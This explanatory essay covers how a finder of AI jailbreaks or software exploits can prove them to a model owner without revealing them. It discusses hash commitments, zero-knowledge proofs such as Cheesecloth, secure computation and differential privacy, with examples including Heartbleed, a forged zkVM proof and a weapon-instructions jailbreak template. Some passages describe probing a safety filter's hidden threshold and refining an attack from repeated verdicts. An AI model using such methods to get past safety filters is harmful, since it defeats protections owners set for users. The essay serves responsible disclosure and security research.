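The finder of the weapon-instructions template may not want to show it to anyone yet. If the finder publishes it, people can use it before the owner fixes the model. If the finder sends it privately to the owner, the owner can block it without paying the finder. The result of a check can be sensitive too, since confirming that a patient's record was in the training data reveals something about the patient.

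### Why neither side will go first

Arrow described this deadlock for information in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that if sellers hide the information, buyers will offer only an average price, and the sellers with the best information will leave the market.

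Suppose half of the attacks offered to an owner are worth $10,000 and the rest don't work. An owner who can't tell them apart should pay at most $5,000 for an unseen one. Some finders with working attacks will refuse to sell at that price, which raises the share of useless offers and lowers the price further.

Reputation helps, because an owner that cheats finders will get fewer reports. But it gives little protection to someone with a jailbreak, because most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. A trusted mediator could test the jailbreak template before the owner pays, but if the model runs on the owner's servers, the template will appear in the owner's logs.

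### What a dated commitment proves

A salted hash can prove that the finder had the template by a certain date. Anthropic used hashes in a similar way in April 2026 for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, over 99% of which were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of bug reports and attack programs. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

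A hash doesn't show that an attack works. The researchers say in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A finder could also commit to a thousand guesses and reveal only the correct one, so it matters that Anthropic promised to release every document on its list. The committed file should contain the finder's name, because otherwise a rival could republish the same hash and claim the template once the finder reveals it.

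### Cheesecloth: proving an exploit without showing it

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to keep an exploit secret while proving that it works. The exploit is an input that triggers a flaw in ordinary software whose code is public.

1. The finder names the program and the kind of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
2. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for MicroRAM, a simple simulated computer whose steps are easy to express as equations.
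3. The finder runs the program on the exploit and records every step.
4. The finder gives a zero-knowledge proof that the record follows MicroRAM's rules and that the flaw occurred.

MicroRAM has one flag for an invalid run and another for a vulnerability. For a public program *P* and a limit of *T* steps, the finder proves that they know an exploit *e* such that

$$\text{invalid}_T(P,e)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{vulnerable}_T(P,e)=1$$

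One test used an old version of FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. This version used the height stated in a GIF file to work out where a block of memory ended, so a file with a carefully chosen height could make it write outside the block. The proof showed that such a file existed without revealing it.

A harder test was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014. A computer could check that a server was still responding by sending it a short message and stating the message's length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so someone who sent 4 bytes and claimed to have sent 500 would get back their 4 bytes plus the next 496 bytes in the server's memory, which could include other people's passwords.

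To prove this leak, Cuéllar and colleagues labelled each password in memory with the connection it came from. Cheesecloth followed the labels as OpenSSL copied data, and set the vulnerability flag if data from one connection went out on another. It follows labels only through operations that definitely preserve the secret, so it misses some leaks but doesn't report false ones. Many other security tools report a leak whenever data might leak, so they would flag a program that reads a secret and always outputs "true", although that output reveals nothing about the secret.

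| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

The researchers used a 128-core computer and flaws that were already public and fixed. They also had to divide FFmpeg into parts by hand to make the proof manageable. The proofs still gave some clues. The OpenSSL proof revealed the kind of flaw, the types of instruction involved, the maximum length of the malicious request and a limit on the number of steps, which might help an expert narrow the search.

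The tests also used an interactive proof, in which the verifier exchanges messages with the finder throughout. A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because the two could have faked it together. Cheesecloth can produce its equations for other proof systems, so a finder who needs to convince the public could choose one that doesn't require a live verifier.

### Smart contracts and payment

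A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, propose proving exploits of these programs in the same way. Smart contracts suit this method because their code is public and every computer on the network must get the same result from the same transaction. On the Ethereum blockchain, a finder could prove that they know a transaction *t* such that

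$$\sigma'=\delta(\sigma,t) \quad\text{and}\quad b(\sigma)-b(\sigma')\ge L$$

Here *σ* is the public state of all accounts, *δ* is Ethereum's rule for updating it, *b* is the contract's balance and *L* is the claimed loss. Proof systems for Ethereum transactions are already in commercial use, so the finder wouldn't have to build one from scratch.

A smart contract could also break the payment deadlock. The finder encrypts the exploit, sends the encrypted file to the owner, and proves that the file contains a working exploit and that the key to decrypt it has a certain hash. The owner puts the reward into a contract that pays for a key with that hash and returns the money if none arrives by a deadline. To collect, the finder has to publish the key, which lets the owner decrypt the file. Other people can see the key, but they don't have the file. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge contingent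 payment.

### A secret attack that others soon worked out

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had found an attack without revealing it. Nobody can carry out the attack yet, but a large enough quantum computer could use it to forge the digital signatures that protect Bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the size of a computer that could do this, with requirements roughly a tenth of the best earlier estimate, but withholds the design of the quantum circuit behind that figure.

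To support the estimate, the researchers wrote a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 inputs. They then proved that their secret circuit had passed. They ran the test in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove what an ordinary program did with a secret input. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard to choose easy ones. If the circuit had failed on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would have been

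$$0.99^{9024}\approx 4\times10^{-40}$$

The mathematics was sound, but the program had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof two weeks later. The circuit in the forged proof appeared to use no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations, but it used about 6 million. The program didn't check that each operation had a valid code number, so when an operation had a carefully chosen invalid number, the program performed it without counting it. Google fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims.

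The zkVM can also have bugs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading zkVMs and found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Some bugs of this kind let a dishonest prover forge a proof that looks genuine. A verifier therefore needs experts to review both the test program and the proof system, so the finder should publish the test program.

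The secret didn't last long either. Gidney, who designed the improved circuit, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a researcher in France matched it about two months after the announcement. The researcher had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He now favours open publication.

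His argument is weaker for a flaw that the owner can fix quickly. Two months of secrecy did little for Bitcoin, which could take years to replace its signatures, but two months might be enough to repair a chat model. Trail of Bits warns that even then, a proof doesn't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders need the technical details.

### When the model is secret as well

To make a Cheesecloth proof, the finder needs both the exploit and the program. With a secret chat model, the finder has the template and the owner has the weights, so neither alone can record the run the proof must describe. The finder could give the template to the owner, who could then prove the result, but the finder wanted to keep the template secret.

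Cheesecloth would also be too slow for a large model. Generating one token with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 billion multiplications, 10,000 times the number of steps in the Heartbleed run. At the same speed, the proof would take about 42 years if each multiplication needed only one step, and each would need more because MicroRAM has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

If the weights are public, the finder can run the model on their own hardware and use a faster proof system designed for neural networks, while keeping the template secret.

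### Secure two-party computation

In secure two-party computation, the owner and the finder compute the verdict together without either seeing the other's input. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private smart contracts, presents secure computation as a practical answer to Arrow's paradox. An enclave can also keep both inputs secret if both sides trust the hardware. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes putting AI agents for the buyer and seller in an enclave, where they can inspect an invention and negotiate a price. If they don't agree, the enclave deletes everything.

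Without an enclave, each side can split its secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and give one share to the other side. To add two secret numbers, each side just adds the shares it holds. Multiplication takes some preparation. The two sides need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. If the finder's input is *x* and the owner's weight is *w*, they jointly reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *w* − *b*. Then

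$$xw = c + db + ea + de$$

Each side can calculate its share of the right-hand side from the shares it holds. Because *a* and *b* are random and the two sides use them only once, *d* and *e* reveal nothing about *x* and *w*.

For example, suppose *x* is 4 and *w* is 3, and the two sides keep only remainders after division by 13. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 9, then *c* is 2, *d* is 11 and *e* is 7. The formula gives 2 + 99 + 42 + 77 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 12, the product of 4 and 3.

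Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, but other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need more complicated methods. The fastest systems prepare single-use keys for these steps beforehand. *FuseFSS* (2026) tested such a system on BERT-large, an older language model with about 340 million parameters, using one GPU for each side. Processing 128 tokens took about 3 seconds, a quarter less than the previous best system of this type took. The two sides exchanged about 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of keys.

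A slow connection makes the computation take much longer. In tests for *SecP-Tuning* (2025), processing 512 tokens with RoBERTa-large, a model of similar size, took about 605 seconds over a 200-megabit connection with a 40-millisecond delay. The fastest version took 103 seconds, but it replaced part of the model with an approximation, so an attack might not work equally well on that version and the original model.

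This overhead is acceptable for a classifier with a few hundred million parameters, because each attempt needs only one pass through the model. At 3 seconds each, 200 attempts would take 10 minutes. A chat model needs a new pass for every token it writes. If answers are 300 tokens long, 200 attempts need 60,000 passes, which would take 50 hours at BERT-large's speed. Many chat models are far larger than BERT-large, so testing the weapon-instructions template this way is probably impractical for now.

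Many of the faster methods also assume that both sides follow the procedure. A dishonest owner could enter the weights of a patched model, so the calculation would have to check them against the owner's commitment, which requires more computation. One side might also receive the verdict first and disconnect before the other gets it. The verdict convinces only the two sides unless the procedure produces a proof or a signature that outsiders can check.

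### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. A 13-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight contains

$$13\times10^9\times16 = 208\times10^9\ \text{bits}$$

so nobody could realistically copy the weights from verdicts alone. Raw outputs can reveal far more. A list of probabilities for 100,000 possible tokens, at 16 bits each, can carry up to 1.6 million bits. The researchers who extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models relied on probabilities like these.

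But one bit can do a lot of harm. If an owner trained a model only on records from an HIV clinic, confirming that the training data included a man's record reveals that he was a patient there. Totals can expose people too. Suppose an owner reports that 41 of its training records come from HIV patients in a small town, then deletes one woman's record at her request and reports 40. Anyone who knows about her request can work out her diagnosis.

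Repeated verdicts can also reveal a secret. If a filter blocks requests that score above a secret threshold between 0 and 1, someone could ask whether the threshold is above 0.5, then keep halving the remaining range. Ten answers would locate it to within about 0.001. A finder could also use verdicts to improve an attack by changing a few words each time and keeping the changes that help.

### Limiting the leak

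The owner can limit the number of verdicts it gives. The limit should cover all finders together, because they can share answers. If an enclave runs the template 200 times and releases only one verdict, the limit doesn't reduce that verdict's accuracy. But it leaves fewer verdicts for other claims and reworded templates, so a bad fix is more likely to go unnoticed. If the verifier sees every answer, the owner may want to limit the runs instead. Cutting them from 200 to 50 would double the margin of error, from about 6 percentage points to 12.

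Coarser results also reveal less. An exact count from 0 to 200 can carry 7.7 bits of information, while a choice of ten bands, such as "20% to 30%", can carry only 3.3. But with bands, a partial fix that cuts the breach rate from 29% to 21% would appear to have done nothing. Bands also don't reliably protect individuals, since one record can move a total from one band to the next.

Adding random noise can give a more exact guarantee, called differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *R* be the noisy result. For every possible result *o*,

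$$\Pr[R(D)=o]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(D')=o]$$

A small *ε* means that including or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. To publish a count with *ε* = 0.1, the owner can add noise with an average size of 10, which keeps the published number within 30 of the true count about 95% of the time. If 250 training documents contain the phrase "marble lantern", the published number will probably be between 220 and 280, which is accurate enough to show that the phrase appears in hundreds of documents.

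The protection weakens with every answer. Someone who asked the same question 100 times and got fresh noise each time could average the answers and usually come within a record or two of the true count. The owner therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out, or give the same noisy answer whenever a question is repeated.

A patient who asks whether the owner used his record needs an exact answer, because noise would hide what he wants to know. The owner should send the answer only to him, after checking that he is the person in the record.
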